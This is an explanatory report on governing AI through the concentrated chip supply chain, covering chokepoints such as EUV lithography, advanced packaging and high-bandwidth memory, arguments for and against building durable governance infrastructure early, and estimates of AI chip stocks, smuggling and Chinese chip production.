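# Building lasting AI governance while the chip supply chain is still concentrated

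## The AI chip supply chain and what could be built on it

AI governance covers the laws, institutions, norms and technical checks through which people try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. One branch works through computing power, or compute, meaning the processors on which developers train and run AI models. Almost all of the most capable processors come from a single supply chain, and at several stages of that chain one to three firms do nearly all the work. Such a stage is called a chokepoint because whoever controls it controls everything downstream. The governments with authority over those firms, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, therefore have leverage over AI that they lack over most software. This leverage is probably temporary, since rivals are building their own supply chains and developers need less compute each year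 for the same result. One strategy is to use it while it lasts to build governance infrastructure, meaning the technical systems, institutions, trained staff, laws and agreed norms through which people can make, check and enforce rules on AI.

### From the lithography machine to the AI developer

A chip factory (a "fab") builds up circuits in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it and etches the pattern in. The projection step is called lithography, and finer patterns need shorter wavelengths of light. Fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the most intricate layers of the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the world's only maker of EUV machines, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take six months and hundreds of steps. About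 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past thirty years are still in use, so an exported lithography machine can go on printing chips for decades.

The fab most likely belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC fabricates the logic die, the part of the chip that computes, and also does the packaging, which joins the die to its memory. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, explains why packaging matters. An AI chip has to fetch data very quickly, so it carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all of it. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory, so TSMC sets them side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, a process called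 CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). Epoch AI separately estimates that TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced fabrication. It also estimates that TSMC makes the logic die about sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before.

Nvidia, the leading designer, owns no fabs and makes no part of the chips that carry its name. The *Business* chapter of its fiscal 2026 annual report lists TSMC and Samsung as foundries, the same three memory makers as suppliers, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors for assembly and testing. AMD, Google and Amazon design rival chips and compete for the same packaging and memory. The finished servers go into data centres, many of which belong to the big cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google). Most AI developers rent their computing from providers like these.

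Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put these stages on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index that competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, times 10,000:

$$HHI = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu's figures, mostly for 2025, are below. The last column divides 10,000 by the index to give the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated.

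| Stage | Who holds it | Leading share | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, mainly TSMC | 92% (country) | not available | – |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% (largest) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | 86% | not available | – |
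| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% (together) | 1,410 | 7 |
| Use of frontier models | about a dozen providers | 19% (largest) | about 1,150 | 9 |

The bottom row is the least reliable, since it records traffic on one routing service, OpenRouter, on a single day in July 2026. It also hides that developers, though spread across many firms, appear to be concentrated in two countries, which matters more to governments than to competition lawyers. Of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68.

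A concentrated stage of the supply chain is more useful for AI governance when most of its output goes into AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic, because most advanced logic went into phones, PCs and other products. Counting HBM stacks therefore gives a much closer estimate of AI chip production than counting logic wafers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on this. Its notes suggest monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly, with EUV machines as a key input, but add that China already has a domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips.

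China also has a chokepoint further upstream. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal chipmakers need. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise barely changes the price of the product. Akimitsu concludes that the threat from a chokepoint is losing the input, and rarely its price. That seems right for minerals but less so for memory, which made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading AI chips by the end of 2025.

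### Why compute rather than data or algorithms

AI developers need data, algorithms (the recipes for learning), compute and skilled people, and a government could in principle regulate any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument for regulating compute that most later work repeats. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and thirteen other institutions. The paper credits T. Hwang with being among the first to point to compute, in 2018, but its list of four properties of compute is original.

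Large compute clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts by one estimate, not counting networking, storage or cooling. A building that uses that much power needs permits and a grid connection, and it shows up on satellite images. These signs don't show what the chips are computing, and an owner could hide the building underground or inside another industrial site at extra cost.

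Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, as a last resort by unplugging it, and two customers cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Published data and algorithms have neither trait, because copies cost almost nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and multiply by their rated speed, and a developer can add up the floating-point operations (FLOPs) that went into a model. Nobody has a comparable unit for a research team's talent. The fourth property is the concentrated supply chain, though Sastry and colleagues note in a footnote that some analysts think fabs could make high-end chips without EUV machines, at a significant loss of efficiency.

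Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, whereas data and algorithms rate "low" on detectability and no higher than "medium" on the other three. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Sastry and colleagues also admit that their focus on deep learning, which uses an unusually large amount of compute, biases the analysis towards their conclusion.

The four properties on this list would not all fade together if chip production became less concentrated. Even if there were ten TSMCs, a chip would still be a physical object that draws power, sits in one place and has a rated speed. But Sastry and colleagues call concentration a key factor that enhances the other three properties. Counting chips, for example, is simple when nearly all of them pass through one company's packaging lines. A strategy that expects concentration to fade therefore depends heavily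 on correctly judging how detectable and countable chips would remain with many producers.

### Training a model and running it

Developers make a model by training it. The model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the model's predictions. Developers usually run training for weeks or months on thousands of chips, linked into one cluster because they have to keep exchanging results.

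Running a model, which the field calls inference, uses the finished weights without changing them. To run one copy, the operator needs only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and respond at a tolerable speed. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip that Nvidia sells), while running one takes only a few. Sastry and colleagues had guessed that running one takes a few dozen. Memory sizes make the lower figure plausible. Barnett gives about one terabyte for the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so four of them hold 1.15 terabytes, although a working system also needs some memory for the requests themselves.

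In total, inference uses more computing than training, because popular services run a great many copies of a model. Sastry and colleagues cite industry estimates that 80 to 90 percent of the computing goes into inference. A government that monitors big clusters may therefore be able to detect the training of a frontier model and its mass deployment, but it is unlikely to detect a small group running a downloaded or stolen copy. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on catastrophic risks from AI, infers that restraint has to come before training, since nobody can yet prove that every copy of a model is gone. The distinction between training and inference is blurring somewhat, because current "reasoning" models do better when they run for longer, and a model that could do AI research might speed up progress through inference alone.

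### The strategy, and a test for it

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that governance through hardware has a window of opportunity whose length depends on how long advanced chipmaking stays concentrated. While a few suppliers serve everyone, a condition that a government imposes on one of them reaches nearly every buyer. The government can use that reach to get things built, some of which may stay in place after buyers have other suppliers. An investment is durable if it remains useful after the chokepoint has weakened.

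Export controls use the same leverage for a different purpose, to deny chips to a rival. Barnett recommends keeping the supply chain concentrated by limiting the spread of chipmaking equipment. This would make the leverage last longer, and a government could do it alongside the strategy, but the strategy assumes that the leverage will weaken anyway.

The candidates fall into five kinds.

- Features in chips, or hardware-enabled mechanisms, which report, prove or limit how somebody uses a chip. One example is location verification. Barnett would have governments require that the next generation of AI chips prove where they are, through a cryptographic proof (an attestation), or else not function. The mechanism would have to be always on, because one that the owner can disable verifies nothing.
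- Verification, meaning the declarations, measurements and inspections by which parties to an agreement check one another. Under the scheme in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), inspectors would track every new AI chip above a set level from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled facility. The scheme presumes that nobody can build a secret fab for such chips, given the size and complexity of a modern one.
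- Reporting duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 obliged American companies to tell the government about any model that they trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (a compute threshold), and to report the location and total power of clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Such a cluster would reach the model threshold in about twelve days at its full theoretical speed.
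- Public expertise: people on the government payroll who can judge an AI system without taking the developer's word for it. The same order gave the new AI Safety Institute, inside the US standards agency NIST, the job of developing standards for evaluating models.
- Norms and channels between states. Barnett suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become, partly for the information and partly to build the minimum of trust that a later agreement would need.

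The test for each investment is whether it still works, works less well, or stops working when the chokepoint weakens.

If a third of the world's AI chips came from packaging lines outside any inspection scheme, inspectors could still count the other two-thirds exactly, but they would no longer know the total, which may be the number that matters for a treaty. A government evaluator, by contrast, can test a model regardless of who made the chips it uses, as long as the developer hands the model over.

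The answer can also depend on how the chokepoint weakens. New chipmakers may appear, the stock of chips already sold may grow so large that control over new ones matters less, or better algorithms may let developers reach a given capability with less compute. A requirement to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would still work if new chipmakers appeared, as long as developers stayed within the law's reach. But if algorithms improved enough that someone could train a dangerous model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the requirement would not cover it.

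The test covers only what happens to chips and compute, but measures can end for other reasons. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and TSMC's share of advanced packaging was still about 90 percent that year.

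## The argument for acting early, and the argument against

A government that suspects it may one day have to restrain AI development can build the means now or wait until the need is clear. Barnett argues for building now. *The Closing Window* asks whether governments that came to see frontier AI as unacceptably risky could still stop its development, and lists fifteen ways they could lose that ability. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours a halt, and he co-wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence that sets out the regime he wants to keep possible. He therefore judges each change by whether a complete halt would still be feasible, a tougher standard than most governments would set themselves.

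### What Barnett wants to keep possible

Under the regime, states ban training above a set amount of compute. They move all AI chip clusters above a certain size into data centres monitored for banned training, and track chip production so that new chips go nowhere else. States also restrict research that would raise general AI capabilities or help developers spread one training run across many small clusters, since either would let people get around the ban. Each state lets the others verify its compliance. Everyone may keep running existing models.

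The ban applies to training because nobody can prove that a finished model has been deleted, since developers hold its weights on many chips at once and save further copies as they go. Barnett's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model is also broad, covering models that could cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either. A model that is merely very good at AI research could qualify while looking harmless to its users.

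Barnett argues that a government would need largely the same infrastructure to slow AI development or to require certain safety techniques, because either way it would have to monitor training within its borders. He accepts that the infrastructure matters less to governments that would rely on liability law or on companies' reports on their safety work.

He sorts the fifteen pathways into four groups and rates how hard each would be to undo.

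| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance fails | Someone subverts the monitoring of chips | Governments cannot track existing chips; they cannot track new production | – |
| Training thresholds erode | – | Developers train across many small clusters; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; new paradigms appear, or models gain ability from running longer |
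| Dangerous models exist | – | – | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run autonomously |
| Politics gets in the way | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics shifts | – |

These ratings are judgements, and Barnett seems inconsistent about one of them. He writes that widespread proliferation of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible, but in his table he rates it only "difficult".

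All five entries in the last column concern algorithms or models, not chips. That makes sense, since a determined government can find a chip but cannot recall an idea or a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But it also means the chokepoint gives governments direct leverage over only the first row of the table. The case for using the chokepoint depends on how the rows connect. Barnett marks which pathways can cause others, and somebody developing a dangerous model can result directly from eight of the other fourteen, including failing to track existing chips and failing to track new ones.

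Barnett wants governments to act before the evidence is in because he sees no warning signs worth waiting for. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or how to measure whether a system could advance AI research by itself. This ignorance alone doesn't justify haste, because it is just as consistent with a window that closed last year as with one that will stay open for two decades. A government that acted now would waste its money in the first case and could have waited in the second. Barnett replies that his measures would cost relatively little today, but he gives no figures.

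Some people who don't want a halt also worry about timing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the history of the internet to warn that the chance to set up effective frameworks may not last indefinitely, though it treats the most extreme risks as uncertain. It also notes, in favour of patience, that courts apply existing law where formal rules are missing, as they did when the US government prosecuted Robert Morris for releasing a worm on the early internet. A government that waits therefore still has some governance, but courts can do little about chips that nobody has counted.

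### A worked decision

A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that building a governance tool, such as a way to monitor chips, costs 1 unit. The tool is worth 20 units if the government comes to need it and it works. The chance that the need arises is 0.2, and the chance that the tool works technically is 0.7. A government that waits spends nothing unless the need arises. It then pays 1 unit, but there is only a 0.3 chance that the chokepoint is still intact, so that the tool can be installed.

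Let *d* be the chance that a technically sound tool, built now, still does its job when the need arises. The expected values are:

$$\text{build now} = 0.2 \times 0.7 \times 20 \times d - 1 = 2.8d - 1$$

$$\text{wait} = 0.2 \times (0.3 \times 0.7 \times 20 - 1) = 0.64$$

If the tool is certain to outlast the chokepoint, *d* is 1 and building now is worth 1.8, nearly three times as much as waiting. If the tool works only while the chokepoint holds, *d* is 0.3 and building now is worth −0.16, which is worse than doing nothing. Building now and waiting are worth the same when *d* is about 0.59.

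The break-even point has a simple structure. Writing *r* for the chance that the chokepoint is intact later, *c* for the cost, *p* for the chance of need, *q* for the chance that the tool works and *V* for its value, building now wins when

$$d > r + \frac{c(1-p)}{pqV}$$

With the numbers above, the break-even point is 0.3 plus 0.29, or 0.59. The second term reflects the burden of acting before anyone knows whether the measure will be needed. It shrinks as the danger looks more likely or more severe. With a 0.5 chance of need, the break-even point falls to 0.37, and with a 0.1 chance it rises to 0.94. Someone who fears human extinction can therefore justify a much less durable measure than someone who expects moderate trouble, and some disputes about whether a measure will last are probably disputes about how bad AI will get.

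The first term does not shrink. If a tool works only while the chokepoint holds, then *d* equals *r*, and building early is worse than waiting however valuable the tool is. The case for building early therefore depends on durability, except when a tool takes so long to build that a late starter would miss the moment. This exception matters because Barnett describes chip monitoring as still at the stage of prototypes and demonstrations. If delay halved the late starter's chance from 0.3 to 0.15, waiting would be worth 0.22 and the break-even point would fall to about 0.44.

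To break even, a tool for governing chips needs a 59 percent chance of surviving new chipmakers, a growing stock of chips already sold, and better algorithms. If those three threats were independent, it would need about an 84 percent chance of surviving each, which is a high bar for any rule that specifies a fixed quantity of compute.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The calculation assumes that a government today knows what to build as well as a later one would. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic reason to doubt this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

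AI chips fit the pattern well. Adding a feature to the next generation is comparatively easy while a few firms design nearly all of them, but nobody yet knows whether the trouble will come from huge training runs, millions of running copies or something else. Including this objection in the calculation substantially weakens the case for building now. Suppose a tool designed today has only a 0.5 chance of working, because it may address the wrong problem, while one designed after the need is clear has a 0.9 chance. Waiting is then worth 0.88, and building now is better only if the tool has at least a 94 percent chance of lasting.

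Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. His remedies include keeping options open, preferring decisions that can be corrected, and managing entrenchment so that a technology does not become too established to change. Barnett makes much the same case when he asks governments to preserve the option of restraint, but Collingridge's advice is more specific about what to build. It supports a reporting threshold that a regulator can lower next year, but not a limit etched permanently into silicon, even though the limit might last longer. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) takes a similar position on policy, recommending acting on the best available evidence, stating the uncertainties,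 watching what happens and revising.

The historical record is also more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds several kinds of case in which societies managed well. In some, the technology was new but the harm was familiar, as with pollution from a new industrial process. This may apply to much of AI. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's book on global AI governance, observes that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that already fall under existing jurisdictions. In other cases, such as nuclear power and civil aviation, control was good despite poor knowledge, because a limited number of competent organisations ran the dangerous equipment and regulators could build monitoring and spare layers of safety into it.

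Frontier training today resembles the nuclear case, with a few operators and large sites. The use of AI is closer to a category that *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists among the hard cases, technologies with diffuse, expansive and poorly defined capabilities. Early action is therefore more likely to succeed if it targets training rather than use. The article also gives a reason not to wait. Regulators have often let a harm spread and then caught up, as they did with polluting cars, but this works only if the damage does not suddenly become irreversible. The damage from a dangerous model would become irreversible once its weights were public.

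One of Collingridge's remedies conflicts with Barnett's advice to keep chipmaking in a few hands. Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's view that many small units of production leave a society with far more options than a few large ones that need specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Barnett's advice would preserve the option of stopping AI, but it would also leave everyone dependent on the same few firms.

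### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will agree on anything binding in time. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, they argue that the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through treaties, that China cannot let outsiders examine confidential model weights, and that most other countries want access to AI more than they want rules. They also argue that lasting international regimes have rarely come from foresight. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to nuclear safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital. On this view, a government that sets up a regime early risks having no other country join it.

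The best reply comes from their own case studies, which suggest that a crisis mostly empowers whatever institutions are already in place. In the financial crisis, the central banks, finance ministries and G20 that led the response already existed, and the Financial Stability Board grew out of an earlier forum. WannaCry, a ransomware attack in 2017, hit more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It changed how Britain handles cyber emergencies because a new national cyber agency was there to coordinate, but it produced little international governance because no institution had the jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. COVID-19 was by far the deadliest of the three crises, yet it left little or no lasting international governance. The World Health Organization had no enforcement powers, and governments argued over where the virus came from. Three cases picked for their variety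 cannot prove a general rule.

Wilkinson and colleagues draw that conclusion themselves. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, as the United States did when it proposed phasing down a class of refrigerant gases years before states agreed to do so at Kigali in 2016. They also want public money for governance technology, including chips that report where and how people use them, before anyone needs it urgently. They call preparing for a crisis a second-best approach. So they are less opposed to building early than their premise suggests, and their dispute is over how much a government can build before the political mood changes. A government could fund research, train staff and set conditions on firms under its own jurisdiction, but it probably could not get rivals to accept inspectors.

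A crisis could strengthen the case for waiting. Frightened governments might cooperate even after chipmaking had spread to several countries, so a late starter's chance of success would no longer depend on the chokepoint. If that chance rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the worked decision, waiting would be worth 1.48, and a tool built now would need an 89 percent chance of lasting to match that. But the crisis might itself be one of Barnett's irreversible events. After Chernobyl, engineers could make other reactors safer. If the crisis began with a dangerous model whose weights were already public, governments would be willing to act but could do little. A financial crash caused by AI would leave them more options.

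### The claim that control over compute is an illusion

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay, disputes the premise that control over chips gives anyone leverage. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. The Chinese developer DeepSeek still released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025, and Huawei is trying to rebuild the whole semiconductor supply chain inside China. The essay argues that the controls have cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars, pushed China into retaliating with bans on critical minerals, and raised the risk of war over Taiwan.

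Most of this evidence is about denying chips to a rival. When the rival has money and engineers, that is much harder than knowing where chips are, and DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about whether an inspector could count the chips in a data centre. The author also expects the controls to hamper Chinese firms for some time, with the pressure easing as domestic production grows. The strategy of building early likewise assumes that the leverage is temporary. He wants work on governance to begin soon, and calls the 24 months to about mid-2027 a critical period for developing guardrails. His proposals include a standing US–China mechanism on AI and stronger public institutes to test models, neither of which needs a chokepoint to keep working.

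The essay's argument about cooperation does count against Barnett. It holds that worldwide guardrails are impossible without China, and that export controls drive China away. Barnett recommends both export controls on chipmaking equipment and a verification regime that China would have to join. He rates a state's refusal of verification as reversible, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. But they were inspecting each other's weapons, and neither controlled the other's supply of parts. Each denial of chips presumably gives China another reason to distrust any monitoring feature that an American firm designs.

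The two also disagree about openness in a way that better design would not resolve. The Cairo Review article calls for the whole industry to publish its model weights, so that outsiders can see how close anyone is to AI that matches general human abilities. Barnett thinks nobody can take back the weights of a dangerous model once a developer publishes them. Both could be right about the models they have in mind, in which case a government would have to decide before release which kind of model it was dealing with.

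## Measurements of how fast control over AI is spreading

How long a governance tool built today would stay useful depends on how fast chips reach new owners, how soon new chipmakers appear, and how quickly developers learn to do more with less compute. Researchers have estimated all three, and their estimates are much better for chips than for algorithms.

### How many AI chips there are and who owns them

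No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates their numbers from company accounts. For Nvidia, it splits the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing among chip models, using executives' remarks about sales, and divides each part by an estimated average price. It compares the results with a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and three million of the newer Blackwell chips by October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its Blackwell estimate is about 15 percent below Huang's figure.

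Adding up chips of different generations would be misleading, because a new chip does several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore converts everything into H100-equivalents:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{chip's peak 8-bit operations per second}}{\text{H100's peak 8-bit operations per second}}$$

One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s on a scale that compares only arithmetic performance. The scale leaves out memory speed, the links between chips and software quality.

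*How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because in April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error of about one million H100-equivalents and described it as around 5 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Inspectors would therefore have far fewer than 20 million physical chips to find, since 100,000 Blackwell chips, for example, make about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

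Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the combined share held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63 percent of the world total in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. But ownership is a poor guide to where a chip is or who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the world total to particular buildings when *How to Catch a GPU* went to press.

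These figures also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world owned when the year began. If sales kept growing at this pace and nobody retired old chips, the chips in use on any given day would make up 40 percent of the world's compute after one year and 16 percent after two.

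This helps a government that wants to add a new feature to chips, because chips without it would soon be a small share of the total. It helps less if the government wants to stop a dangerous training run, because old chips keep working. Barnett argues that the absolute quantity of untracked hardware may matter even if its share is small. The 3.36 million H100-equivalents with small or unknown owners would fill more than thirty clusters of 100,000 H100s each, although nobody could easily gather them in one place.

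### Chips that reach China

China's 1.12 million H100-equivalents include the chips that Nvidia sold there legally, which Epoch AI puts at about 400,000 since 2022. Most of the rest presumably came from Huawei. The figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may outnumber the legal ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

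Adding the median to the 1.12 million gives China about 9 percent of the world total. Epoch AI separately estimates from customs records and Chinese production that about 10 percent of the AI compute since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. The two estimates are not fully independent, and one counts compute by owner while the other counts it by location, but their agreement suggests that China's share is closer to a tenth than to a third.

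The smuggling estimate is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling went undetected, or how many of the missing chips ended up in China. In 2026, American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with shipping at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly up to $2.5 billion. The Singaporean cloud firm Megaspeed also faces smuggling allegations.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference was all spent on Blackwell servers at about $46,000 per chip, it bought about 70,000 chips, or around 170,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than half of Epoch AI's lower bound, through Malaysia alone. But part of the difference could come from how the two customs services value goods or record their origin,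 and the servers may have held older chips.

Legal sales of AI chips to China have risen and fallen with American policy. In April 2025, the US government banned sales to China of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for that market. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. IFP, an American policy institute that argues for tight export controls, put the number of H200s made for China at 250,000 in early 2026. That would be about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a large addition to China's earlier legal purchases.

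Eastland reported in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country. It had still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Congressional leaders had also agreed to attach three China bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

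All of these counts omit rented compute. A Chinese company can rent American chips in a data centre abroad without owning or importing any, and Epoch AI counts those chips as the cloud provider's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from renting clusters large enough to train advanced models.

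### What China makes for itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC, China's most advanced chip foundry, makes most of Huawei's new chips. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, report figures from the market-research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44 percent. Total shipments in China were about two million.

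IDC counts units, so a weak chip counts the same as a powerful one. It also does not specify which Nvidia products it includes or whether it counts smuggled chips. Ranking suppliers by computing power can give a different result. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of computing power in China in the year before its count, at least in rated operations per second.

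Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based the estimate on how much memory Huawei could get from each source. To sell all of the chips within the year, Huawei would have to ship over 900,000 in the second half, which would be a sharp acceleration.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
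| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Korean HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 percent of these chips use Chinese-made HBM. Chinese firms bought more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. The 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, or at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's margin of error. The gap in practice is probably wider, since Huawei's software is much less mature. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but the teams never completed a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

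**Lithography.** China has no EUV machines for advanced chipmaking, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made ones until after 2030. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. To print fine features with them, it has to expose the same layer several times, which slows production and adds errors. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold lead through 2030, and SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process.

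A less mature process also limits the size of a chip. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so the share of dies without one, the yield, drops exponentially with their area:

$$\text{yield} = e^{-DA}$$

Here *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Huawei cut its logic dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres between the 910C and the 950. With an invented defect density of 0.2, this would raise the yield from 26 to 45 percent and give about 70 percent more working silicon per wafer, although each die does less.

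Controls on lithography are also incomplete. ASML still expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Eastland. One of the bills in Congress would restrict more of these sales and require ASML's staff to get American permission to service restricted machines that China already has.

**Packaging.** Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. Denser transistors would raise performance by only about 20 percent, so the remaining gain of about 3.3-fold has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. The plan therefore depends on whether Huawei's Chinese packaging partners can assemble very large packages without ruining too many. TSMC is enlarging its packages too, from 5.5 times the size of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory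 (HBM) were the two bottlenecks on the world's AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

**Memory.** China's memory makers are catching up faster than its foundries. CXMT, the largest of them, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two factors:

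$$\text{compute gap} = \text{gap in usable HBM} \times \text{gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM}$$

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much memory for its chips as Chinese chipmakers do and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it makes nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028, Chinese memory would be much less of a constraint, with Nvidia's advantage down to 11 times. But Nvidia's better chips would get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it would still make about 100 times as much compute.

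Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028, its output would rise to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, and it would cost over $40 billion.

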